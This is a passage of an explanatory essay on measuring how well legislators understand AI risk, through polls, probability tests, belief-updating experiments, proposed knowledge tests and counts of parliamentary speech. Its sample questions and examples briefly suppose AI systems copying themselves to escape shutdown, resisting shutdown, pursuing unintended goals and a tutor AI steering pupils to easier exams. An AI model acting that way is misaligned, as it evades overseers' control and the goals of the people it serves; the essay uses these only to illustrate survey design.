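Suppose, with invented numbers, that 130 of the 650 MPs are interested in AI and 520 are not. A pollster gets answers from 50 of each. Of those polled, 20 interested MPs and 3 of the others claim to understand AI's implications, so the poll result is 23%. If the same proportions hold across the House, 52 interested MPs and about 31 others would make the claim, or 13% of all MPs. Polling 100 of each group would cut the margin of sampling error from 9 points to about 6, but the poll would still overstate the share at 23%.

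The error could run the other way if studying AI makes MPs more modest about it. Nobody can tell from the answers alone.

Pollsters correct for some differences by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), a poll of 100 MPs on another subject, used weights for party, region, age, length of service and how marginal each MP's seat was. It did not weight for interest in the subject, which no public list records. A pollster could reduce the effect of interest in AI on who responds by inviting MPs to a survey about several subjects and not mentioning AI in the invitation.

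The state legislators' survey is much more exposed to this than Appraise's. Its sampling margin would also be about 9 points, because the margin depends mainly on how many people answer. But Jacobson and colleagues told legislators that the survey was about AI policy, and about 98% of them did not take part. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole in gender, chamber and years of service, but it had too many Republicans (65%, compared with 54% of all state legislators) and nobody from six states, including California and Texas. It may have differed far more in its interest in AI, so the finding that 65% wanted to start regulating is best read as describing only the legislators interested enough to reply.

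### Asking a question with a right answer

The Royal Statistical Society has twice tested British MPs' knowledge of probability. In late 2011, interviewers asked 97 MPs in person for the chance of getting two heads from two coin spins. As Masters recounts in *Behind the numbers*, 40% gave the correct answer, 25%. In the winter of 2021–22, a different company put almost the same question to 101 MPs online, and 52% got it right.

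Masters calls an improvement likely, but his 95% range for the change runs from a 1-point fall to a 24-point rise. The new version of the test also specified a "fair" coin, and MPs took it at a computer, where they could look up the answer or ask an aide more easily than with an interviewer in the room.

The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 45% of MPs in 2011 and 32% in the later round chose the same wrong answer, 50%. If they had been guessing, their answers would have been spread more evenly over the options. Most of the MPs who got it wrong seem to have shared one mistaken idea, which a trainer could correct quickly. Asking MPs whether they feel good at probability would not have revealed it.

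The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What is the chance of an MP being wrong?* notes that about 75% of MPs in the 2011 survey felt confident when dealing with numbers. Since 60% failed to give the right answer, at least 35% were confident and still failed. MPs' ratings of their own understanding of AI could be just as unreliable, although the errors may be different. Only 23% of MPs in Appraise's poll claimed to understand AI's implications, so at most 23% overrated themselves, but any number of the others could have underrated themselves.

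A comparison group also makes a score easier to judge. The Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails* (2022) reports that only one in four of 2,001 British adults answered the coin question correctly. Half of MPs got this simple sum wrong, but they still did twice as well as the public.

Comparisons between groups of MPs need more caution. In 2011, 77% of Labour MPs and 47% of Conservatives got the coin question wrong. Ten years later, the parties were 3 points apart, with Labour ahead. The 2011 result alone would have been a poor basis for concluding that Labour MPs could not do probability.

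The later round included a harder question. It asked MPs how likely you are to have a virus if you test positive and the test gives a false positive to 1 in 1,000 people who do not have it. Only 16% correctly answered that there was not enough information. The chance depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the virus is. If the test catches every infection, a positive result means about a 9% chance of infection when 1 person in 10,000 has the virus, but about 99% when 1 in 10 has it. The base rate also matters when judging a legislator by a speech. Guessing among the four percentages offered and "Not enough information to know" would have produced about 20% correct answers. But there was also a "Don't know" option, which a cautious MP who sensed that something was missing could have ticked instead.

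Masters warns that a few questions cannot measure everything statistical literacy might mean. A short test on AI would have the same limitation, but it would still provide information that the polls do not.

### Three questions about AI

No published survey appears to have given politicians factual questions about AI risk and reported their scores. The Zambian assessment may come closest, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union does not list the misconceptions the assessment found.

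Here are three possible questions that worried and sceptical legislators could both answer correctly, and that do not depend on what the newest systems can do. Each would also include "Don't know" as an answer option.

*Which of these would be a loss of control, whether or not you think it could happen?*

- A political campaign uses AI to fake a recording of its opponent.
- A hospital's AI system misreads scans until the hospital switches it off.
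- An AI system copies itself to outside computers and nobody can stop it.
- A bank replaces most of its call-centre staff with AI.

The third answer is correct. The second should attract people who think any malfunction is a loss of control. A sceptic can choose the third and still believe that what it describes is science fiction.

*Which statement would researchers who fear loss of control and researchers who dismiss it both accept?*

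- An AI system could resist a shutdown only if it were conscious.
- An AI system can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended.
- AI will eventually do every task better than people.
- Monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The second answer is correct, and the software agent that kept going to the coin's old position is an example. The two sides disagree about the third and fourth. A legislator who has heard only from worried researchers might choose the third, and one who has heard only from sceptics might choose the fourth.

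*A court orders a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model, and the company obeys at once. Which fact would mean that people could still use the model?*

- The company had trained it in another country.
- It had passed all its safety tests.
- Customers had paid for a year in advance.
- The company had let people download it.

The fourth answer is correct. The question tests whether a legislator can see the limits of a policy, and she can answer it whether or not she thinks courts should have this power.

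An MP who guessed at random among the four answers would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three questions right, so if 100 MPs guessed, only one or two would be likely to get a perfect score. A bigger danger is a hidden bias towards one side. To check for it, the pollster could first give the questions to 20 AI researchers who fear loss of control and 20 who dismiss it. If one group did clearly worse on a question, the pollster should rewrite it, because it would have the same fault as the survey question about evolution that Kahan criticised.

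The poll should also ask MPs whether they feel they understand AI risk, to show how well that feeling predicts their test results. Suppose 30 of 100 MPs got every question right, and 15 of those 30 had said they understood, compared with 14 of the other 70. The claim to understand would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 (50% divided by 20%). Pollsters could use that ratio to interpret later surveys that asked only about the feeling, although with so few MPs it would be a rough estimate.

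Persuading MPs to take the test would be difficult. Those who expected to do badly would have even more reason to decline than with an ordinary poll, so the pollster would need to promise never to publish individual scores. MPs could also easily cheat on an online version by pasting the questions into a chatbot, so it would be better to send an interviewer, as the Royal Statistical Society did in 2011.

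## Experiments that give politicians information

A knowledge test can show what politicians know, but not how they learned it. If legislators who attend a briefing on AI then talk about AI more than their colleagues do, the briefing may have changed them, or they may have attended because they were already interested. Counting more of their speeches would not show which explanation is right.

Researchers can test whether a briefing has an effect by choosing at random who gets it. If a computer picks half of 200 legislators, the two halves will be roughly alike in interest, party and staff, so a later difference too big to be chance probably comes from the briefing. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), which describes an experiment inside a state legislature, points out that politicians do not normally receive information at random, so earlier research had to rely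 on indirect tests.

Random assignment shows the average effect of information on a group of politicians, but it doesn't identify which of them changed in response. The value of an experiment also depends on what the researchers measure afterwards, such as clicks, beliefs, new policies or answers to questions.

### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on US state legislators. The two researchers ran it shortly before they helped conduct the survey of state legislators that only 2% of offices answered. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think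 tank and a link to its website. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions.

All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link to further material, who registered and who attended. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 128 would have done so after expert information and 134 after a story.

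The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that this was true regardless of party. This is useful because someone who counted speeches might have concluded that one party would listen only to arguments about competition with China.

The summary also calls the stories "just as persuasive as expert information" and suggests that they help legislators learn about the subject quickly, but the experiment only weakly supports either claim. A click shows that somebody in the office, possibly an aide, wanted to see more, but not that anyone read the page, believed it or could explain it a week later. Attending a webinar takes more time, but a legislator can attend one without paying attention.

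Clicks are hardly evidence about understanding, and a click could even be a sign of knowing less. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, perhaps because the material was new to them. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, which may only mean that their staff had time to open links. The results are strong evidence of attention, because Schiff and Schiff emailed nearly every state legislator in the country and registered their plan in advance.

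### Asking for a belief twice

Other researchers have asked officials what they believe, shown them evidence, and asked again. These studies were about schooling and tax, but the method would also work for AI.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, recruited 764 Brazilian local officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Working alone on a tablet, each official predicted how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. They answered in standard deviations, a unit based on how spread out children's scores are. The tablet gave the effect of an extra year of high school, 0.2 standard deviations, as a comparison.

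The officials could then bid for the result of a real study, using tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they bid 45 of their 100 tickets, and those 45 were worth roughly $36. To avoid testing only curious officials, the researchers set the price at zero for 80–90% of them, so they saw the result whatever they had bid. Officials who saw a result then made a new prediction.

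The two predictions show how much weight an official put on the study:

weight = (new belief − old belief) / (study result − old belief)

An official who expected an effect of 0.5, saw a result of 0.2 and revised the estimate to 0.4 gave the study a weight of one third, which was about the average weight.

Under Bayes' rule, the weight an official should give a study's result depends on how sure the official was beforehand and how precise the study is. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution, the weight should be the variance of the official's earlier belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. An official who was very unsure should therefore change their estimate a lot, and a large study should change everyone's estimate more than a small one.

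The officials gave more weight to the larger study, but not enough. One study covered 1,420 people in Colombia, about 11 times as many as the 130 covered by another in Jamaica. If precision depends only on size, the ratio of the weight officials put on the study to the weight they put on their old belief should also have been about 11 times as high for Colombia, but it was 1.8 times as high.

This method works better for groups than for individuals. About 28% of the officials seemed to ignore the study, 15% moved away from its result and 13% overshot it. But the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so a change from 0.46 to 0.54 would have looked like no change. An official who did not move might also have had good reasons to be sure already. Hjort and colleagues asked only for a single best guess, so they could not tell how far any official should have moved.

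Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked people to spread probability over a range of possible results. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at development banks' workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning officials such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

Participants imagined a programme to raise school enrolment from 90% and used sliders to show how likely they thought each possible effect was. They then saw two invented results, randomly set to be either better or worse than they had predicted. Some also saw confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is, and these were wide for some people and narrow for others. Participants then set the sliders again.

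Before seeing results, the policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain, although they reported knowing less about such programmes. A listener might hear that certainty in a speech but could not compare it with the speaker's knowledge.

Participants also changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and there was weaker evidence that they paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant seeing six new studies, with made-up results resembling the real evidence on cash transfers. Afterward, the participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone who followed Bayes' rule, and the participant's range of uncertainty would be 31% too narrow. The policymakers did not seem more biased than the researchers, but with only about 80 policymakers, the comparison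 could have missed a modest difference.

Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among the Brazilians. The two groups differed in many ways, and one saw real studies while the other saw invented ones, so we can't yet conclude that politicians in general are too optimistic about evidence.

This method suits AI risk because a sceptic can do well on it. Suppose an interviewer asks two legislators how often a certain AI model tries to copy itself elsewhere when told in a test that it is about to be shut down. One guesses 2% and the other 60%. The interviewer then tells them that it happened in 20% of tests. Both should move their estimates towards 20%, and move them further if there were 2,000 tests than if there were 20. Neither has to change how worried they are about AI in general. An aide would also struggle to script the answer without knowing which result the interviewer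 will present.

These experiments measure only part of what a politician understands. A legislator could revise her guess perfectly without knowing why a model might copy itself. The experiments also require a quantity that someone has measured, and nobody can run repeated tests to measure the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### What the mayors did later

Beliefs that change within a few minutes may not stay changed. Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,818 newly elected or re-elected Brazilian mayors at a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% of those invited attended.

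Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the uninvited group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points, although the 95% range is about zero to 21.

Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so the researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, rather than comparing attendees with non-attendees. The difference was about 4 points, which they then scaled up to account for the invited mayors who never attended.

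They also asked how much the letters would raise tax compliance. The session had given a figure of 12%, and people in the uninvited group were off by about 7 points on average. Well over a year after the session, attendance still reduced that error by about a fifth. The improvement was at least as large among the tax staff, most of whom had presumably not been at the session, so some of the knowledge had spread through the office.

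The new letters are weaker evidence that the mayors understood the research. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. The same doubt would apply to a legislator who sponsored an AI bill after a briefing.

### Experiments on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a briefing helps legislators, their staff or officials understand AI risk. The closest studies measure other people's concern about AI risk rather than their understanding of it.

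Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

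Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

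There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from hearing a persuasive speaker and then answering the same question again. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results overstate the change.

Kestin and Soares suggest that people who raised their estimates and became more confident had gained clarity. That may be true, but people can also become more confident after misunderstanding an argument. A newcomer who went from 50% to 70% might be unable to say how AI would escape human control, and the survey had no question about this.

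People who already know the field seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to attribute to the reading. Training for politicians that was judged by how worried they became would therefore tend to get its best results from those who knew least at the start.

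### A trial that would measure understanding

The best model for such a trial is *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026), which tested a course on statistics. The researchers recruited 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The politicians signed up for a date and time, knowing only that the course would be about either using evidence or involving citizens in government. The researchers then randomly assigned each politician to one of these two-hour courses. The evidence course raised statistical literacy. Because both groups had agreed to attend and spent the same amount of time, greater willingness to attend cannot explain the result.

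A trial could offer some legislators a two-hour briefing on AI risk and others a two-hour course on another subject, such as parliamentary budgeting. The briefing should present the arguments of worried and sceptical researchers in terms that each side accepts. Organisers should assign whole offices to each group, rather than individuals, because people share what they learn. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, reports that when Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills, their office mates changed their behaviour too. If office mates were split between the groups, the comparison would understate the briefing's effect.

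The test should come about three months later, when politeness and short-term memory matter less. A much longer wait would lose too many people. The Brazilian interviewers, who called after more than a year, reached only half of the mayors. An interviewer who does not know which course each politician took should ask open questions on all four parts of the definition of understanding. The politicians should answer without help from an aide or chatbot.

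The test should use examples that were not in the briefing. If the briefing used the software agent that kept returning to the coin's old position, the test could describe an AI tutor that was supposed to help pupils learn but has started steering them towards easier exams, and ask what has gone wrong. The interviewer should ask separately how worried the legislator is, because a briefing that raised worry but not test scores would have persuaded people without teaching them. A briefing that improved scores might still be a success even if legislators were no more worried afterwards.

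Someone should then remove names, parties and any mention of the course from the transcripts. Two scorers, one worried about loss of control and one sceptical, should mark them against a scheme that the researchers published before the trial. If the scorers often disagree, the scheme is probably too vague or favours one side.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

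Here d is the difference the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose scores run from 0 to 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and a gain of 2 points would be worth having. Then d is 0.5, and each group needs 63 people.

If a quarter of participants skip the test, the organisers must recruit 84 per group. Assigning whole offices to groups raises the number again, because people who work together tend to get similar scores. With two people from each office and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, the required number rises by 30%, to about 110 per group, or 220 people from 110 offices. Recruiting that many would be hard in one national parliament but feasible across several US state legislatures.

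The trial needs fewer people if they sign up before the organisers assign them to groups. If the organisers instead invited a random half of legislators and only 38% came, as in Brazil, the average gain among those invited would shrink from 2 points to about 0.8. Before allowing for dropouts or shared offices, the trial would then need roughly 440 people per group, or 880 in total, which is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons.

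The researchers could also count how often each group mentioned AI in speeches over the following year. If the briefed legislators scored higher on the test but did not mention AI more often, the count would have missed what they learned. If they mentioned AI more often but scored no higher, the count would have measured only their attention to AI.

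## Counting AI in parliamentary speech

Most parliaments publish what their members say, so researchers can count how often thousands of politicians talk about AI without needing them to agree to a test. These counts measure attention fairly well, but they depend on many small decisions about what to count, and a total can rise for reasons unrelated to what politicians have learned.

### From transcripts to percentages

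*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studies how parliaments talk about AI and work. Its method has five steps, and simpler counts use only some of them.

They first collected speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 from the official records of 33 national parliaments. Removing procedural remarks and anything said by the chair left 1,514,950 speeches, most of them from debates of the full lower house. The 33 countries are the ones whose records could be split into individual speeches, so they are not a random sample.

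They then searched the speeches for keywords about AI, automation and algorithms in each language. They kept the list broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover missed ones. The search retrieved 19,411 speeches, or about 1.3% of the total.

The third step was to filter these speeches with a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to whether they connected AI with work. Using a language model instead of human readers to sort or score texts is called model coding. The filter kept 5,317 speeches, about 27% of those retrieved. Of these, 3,076 connected AI with work directly, for example by linking it to wages, and the rest did so more loosely, for example through productivity.

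The model then labelled each speech's frame, which is the way a speaker defines an issue. One set of labels recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both. Another recorded the speaker's preferred response, such as regulating AI, investing in it, training workers or compensating them. Chueri and Törnberg did not tell the model which kind of party the speaker belonged to. This made the labels less likely to reflect stereotypes about parties, although many speeches make the speaker's party obvious.

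Finally, they divided the number of speeches of each kind by the total number of speeches. Without this step, a parliament that sat longer would seem more interested in AI.

A count by the news site PoliticsHome shows how an election can distort comparisons between years. A Labour MP had said that speeches beginning "I rise to speak" were probably written with ChatGPT. PoliticsHome found the phrase 601 times in part of 2025, compared with 131 times in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023. Parliament did not sit for several weeks in 2024 because of a general election, so that year's figure was bound to be low. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may rely more on stock phrases.

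Percentages can also mislead. *Why are MPs speaking more often but for less time?* (Bhattacharya and Holden Bates, 2024) describes a change in speaking habits that would affect any count of speeches. Suppose an MP used to give one long speech on five subjects, including AI, and now gives five short ones, one on each subject. The share of her speeches that mention AI falls from 100% to 20%, even if she says the same words.

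### Checking the model against a person

Suppose a person reads 100 speeches and decides that 20 are about loss of control. A model picks 16 speeches, and 12 of them are among the person's 20. The model's precision, the share of its picks that are correct, is 12/16, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the relevant speeches that it picked, is 12/20, or 60%.

The model and the person agree on 88 of the 100 speeches, because both pick 12 and both reject 76. That sounds impressive, but a model that picked nothing at all would agree with the person on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

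kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both had picked the same numbers of speeches at random, they would both have picked a given speech 3.2% of the time (20% × 16%) and both rejected it 67.2% of the time (80% × 84%). Chance agreement is therefore 70.4%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the model that picked nothing would score 0.

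Chueri and Törnberg had their lead coder read 538 speeches and compared the results with the model's. The model identified speeches about AI and work with 96.9% precision and 95.7% recall, and kappa was 0.947. Those percentages imply that the model and the coder both picked 155 speeches, the model alone picked 5 and the coder alone picked 7.

A second person then coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult, including borderline cases and earlier disagreements. Kappa fell to 0.679, with disagreement on about 27 speeches. Most cases in a study coding whether speakers *understood* loss of control would probably be difficult too, so its kappa would probably be closer to 0.679 than to the earlier figure.

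The 95.7% recall probably does not count relevant speeches that the keyword search missed. About 30% of the 538 test speeches concerned AI and work, close to the 27% in the retrieved set, whereas a random sample of 538 from all the speeches would have contained about two such speeches. The test speeches therefore seem to have come from the retrieved set. If a member warned about "machines that will replace our nurses" without using a keyword, the search would have missed the speech and the model would never have received it.

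### A threefold rise

Between 2023 and the first four months of 2026, the share of speeches that contained one of the keywords rose from 1.06% to 1.70%. The share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives AI-and-work speeches as a share of all speeches:

- 2023: 1.06% × 18.0% = 0.19%
- 2026: 1.70% × 33.8% = 0.57%

Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled, although they still made up only about 6 in every 1,000.

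This is better evidence than the rise from 1.06% to 1.70%, which counts unfiltered keyword hits and could include, for example, a speech about automated passport gates. The multiplication removes this problem because the number of retrieved speeches cancels out, leaving only speeches that passed the filter. The model also made far too few mistakes on the 538 test speeches for its errors to explain a threefold rise, unless it became much less accurate on later speeches.

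Chueri and Törnberg found that different kinds of party gave similar amounts of attention to AI and work. Liberal parties had the highest estimated share of speeches on this topic, and green and radical-left parties the lowest, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially.

The parties differed much more in how they framed the subject. Among radical-left speeches that took a clear view of what AI meant for work, about 90% described a threat and fewer than a third described an opportunity. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches and a threat in about a third. Social democrats described both about equally often, and greens tended to describe a threat more often than an opportunity.

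They also differed over what to do. Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, compared with 21.8% for regulation or restriction, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensation, such as unemployment insurance. The radical left mostly wanted regulation, while greens were evenly split between regulation and investment.

The radical left talks most about AI's threat to work, but this doesn't show that it understands AI's effects on work best. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that parties fit AI into what they already say about workers, business and national competition. A socialist who says that AI will destroy jobs and a liberal who says that it will create them could each be repeating their party's usual message, or could have studied the evidence carefully.

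Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe an opportunity, after adjusting for party type, country and year. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that entering government causes this. If it does, a politician could switch from one frame to the other after an election without learning anything new about AI.

The "threat" label covers more than harms caused by AI. When the researchers grouped the threats by topic, job losses and lost income made up 53.1%, but another 14.8% concerned falling behind in the AI economy. A speaker who wanted the country to adopt AI faster could therefore count as describing a threat. The grouping was exploratory, and the researchers did not validate it as they did the labels.

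These counts do not measure how parliaments talk about loss of control. The filter discarded 14,094 of the retrieved speeches because they did not connect AI with work. It would have discarded even a speech that accurately explained how AI might escape human control, unless the speech also mentioned jobs.

### Simpler counts

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a widely cited count in its annual AI Index. The index's *Policy and Governance* reports 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023. The total has grown more than ninefold since 2016.

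*Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) uses these figures, rather than a new count, to show that parliamentary attention to AI has grown dramatically. It explains that each "mention" is a proceeding that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" at least once. A six-hour debate about AI therefore counts the same as a farming debate that refers to it once, and a debate that used only the term "ChatGPT" would not count. Because the figure is a total, not a share of all proceedings, it would also rise if parliaments met more often.

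Bar-Siman-Tov also reports the Index's count of AI mentions in US congressional committee reports, which rose 83.8% from the previous Congress to 136 in 2023–24. As an example of legislators' growing awareness, he quotes a member of Congress who said that "the age of AI is here and expansion is absolute and unstoppable". A keyword search would count that remark the same as a careful explanation of how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

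The next edition of the Index, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), measures congressional attention by the number of witnesses at hearings about AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. By this measure, attention was lower in 2025 than in 2023, although committees might have questioned fewer witnesses for longer. Industry's share of the witnesses grew from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025.

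### Counting "superintelligence"

Nobody appears to have published a count of the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "existential risk" in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Such a count would be easy to make but harder to interpret.

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in oral questions on 26 January 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and again on 29 January and 3 February. Three discussions in nine days would appear as a sharp rise on a graph, but that rise alone would not show that the Lords had suddenly grasped the issue.

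Some of the rise reflects the work of one organisation. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, records two peers thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath did so when he opened the 29 January debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Three weeks earlier, Lord Fairfax of Cameron had thanked the group for its support "in preparing this speech". Both peers may understand the subject very well, but a count would treat their speeches as independent signs of interest, and most speakers who get help do not mention it.

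Replies raise the count further. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong could hardly have answered for the government without using the word. According to Parallel Parliament, he began by saying that there was "considerable debate around AI superintelligence".

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling a witness at a hearing that his testimony "makes clear that artificial superintelligence, ASI, is one of the largest existential threats". A search for "superintelligence" or "existential" would find this sentence, but she was summarising what the witness had told her committee.

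A more useful count would include only speakers who raised the subject without being asked, and count each of them once. It could also group speeches that share long runs of identical words, since these probably came from the same briefing. The total would be much smaller, but closer to the number of politicians who chose to talk about superintelligence.

### The same politician in different places

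The political scientist Kelsey Shoub and three colleagues analysed nearly 800,000 public statements that 440 members of Congress made in 2019 and 2020. The statements were tweets, Facebook posts, newsletters, press releases and one-minute speeches in the House. According to a press release from UMass Amherst, where Shoub works, members used the most polarising language on social media and the least in newsletters and floor speeches.

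The study presents a problem for anyone who judges what politicians know from how they talk, though it was not about AI. A member who tweets in the morning and speaks in the House that afternoon knows the same things both times, so a difference in language probably comes from the audience or the format. A researcher who compared one party's tweets about AI with another party's floor speeches could mistake this effect for a difference between the parties. If politicians moved their comments about AI from one venue to another, a researcher could also mistake the effect for a change in what they know.

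Counts of parliamentary speech may miss some of the frankest discussion. In April 2026, members of a congressional subcommittee aired their fears about AI at a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes the conversation as taking an existential turn, although members also worried about chatbots handling sensitive government data and AI making pornographic images of real people. Chueri and Törnberg's data would not include the roundtable, because it was not a debate of the full House, or the three discussions in the Lords, because the Lords is an upper house.

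Researchers have also counted topics in hearings. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes an analysis of 28 hearings that year. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. These differences may reflect what members like to emphasise in public more than what interests them, since Schiff and Schiff found no such party divide in how state legislators' offices responded to emails.

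Chamber of Progress, a coalition with technology companies as partners, found that lawmakers had started the year talking about a new federal agency for AI and ended it discussing rules for specific harms in each sector. The study's author concluded from this that Congress had "made the effort to get up to speed on AI". That may be right, but the change of topic is weak evidence for it, because members could have understood the case for a new agency and dropped it because it had too few votes.

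### Speeches that a chatbot wrote

Politicians have long used speechwriters, but a chatbot can now write any office a competent paragraph about misalignment in seconds. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of extensions of remarks, which members add to the record without reading them aloud, often to congratulate somebody.

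These figures depend heavily on Pangram's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 100 human-written speeches, about a third of the 3% would be mistakes. Decker could have checked this by testing speeches from before ChatGPT's release, when almost any flag would be a false alarm, but he reports no such test. He relies on Pangram's reputation for avoiding false alarms, and somebody at the company gave him free use of the program. After discovering a statistical error, he also withdrew his finding that staff carry their AI habits from office to office, but it still appears in his introduction.

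Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, reports higher figures from a rival detector, which classed 8.4% of floor speeches in 2025 as likely AI-written, and 12.2% of those up to 17 August 2026. Gillham founded Originality.ai, which sells the detector, so he benefits if people think AI writing is common. His figures cover a later period than Decker's and leave out speeches of 100 words or fewer, which might explain the gap. The two detectors might also classify the same speeches differently. Running both on the same speeches, along with a few thousand from 2015, would show how much of the gap comes from the detectors.

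Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before the chatbot era and on AI-written versions of the same texts. They measured false alarms on texts from 2021 and most of 2022 that they had kept out of training, a kind of check that Decker's work lacks. They found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022 onwards. They studied written statements and motions rather than speeches, partly because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk, so their result does not show what share of speeches AI wrote.

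Even a low rate matters if AI drafts differ from what politicians would otherwise have said. Decker found that AI-written texts referred less often to particular bills or other specifics. They were also more socially progressive than other texts from members of the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. He suspects this reflects the chatbots' style and which texts members choose to write with AI. A researcher counting frames could still mistake it for a change in members' opinions.

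AI can also increase the number of parliamentary questions. The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026), a diary column, reports that written questions from British MPs and peers doubled in 2025, and that House of Commons clerks blamed AI. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, has suggested another possible cause, that ambitious new MPs ask more questions. Either way, the number of written questions about AI risk could have doubled that year without becoming a larger share of all written questions.

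This makes it harder to compare years. A legislator who explained misalignment in a speech in 2021 had probably read about it or employed somebody who had. By 2026, a legislator might only have had to ask a chatbot for the same paragraph. If so, the later speech is weaker evidence of understanding, and a graph that weights both speeches equally would exaggerate how much legislators have learned.

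### What silence can show

Counts of speech are good evidence that parliaments pay more attention to AI than they did in 2023. The rise appears in filtered data from 33 countries and is too large to be explained by coding errors. It is consistent with legislators understanding AI much better, no better, or worse, because no step in the counting checks whether speakers are correct. A high kappa doesn't show this either, since a person and a model can agree on labeling a confused speech "threat".

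A count can sometimes give better evidence that understanding is rare. Suppose 100 members of a 650-seat chamber understood loss of control, and each had a 5% chance of mentioning it during a year. If they decided independently, there would be only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) that none of them mentioned it. Although one member's silence is weak evidence, a year of silence from the whole chamber would suggest that far fewer than 100 members understood the risk, or that they had a shared reason to keep quiet, such as an instruction from party leaders.

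## Judging individual legislators by what they say

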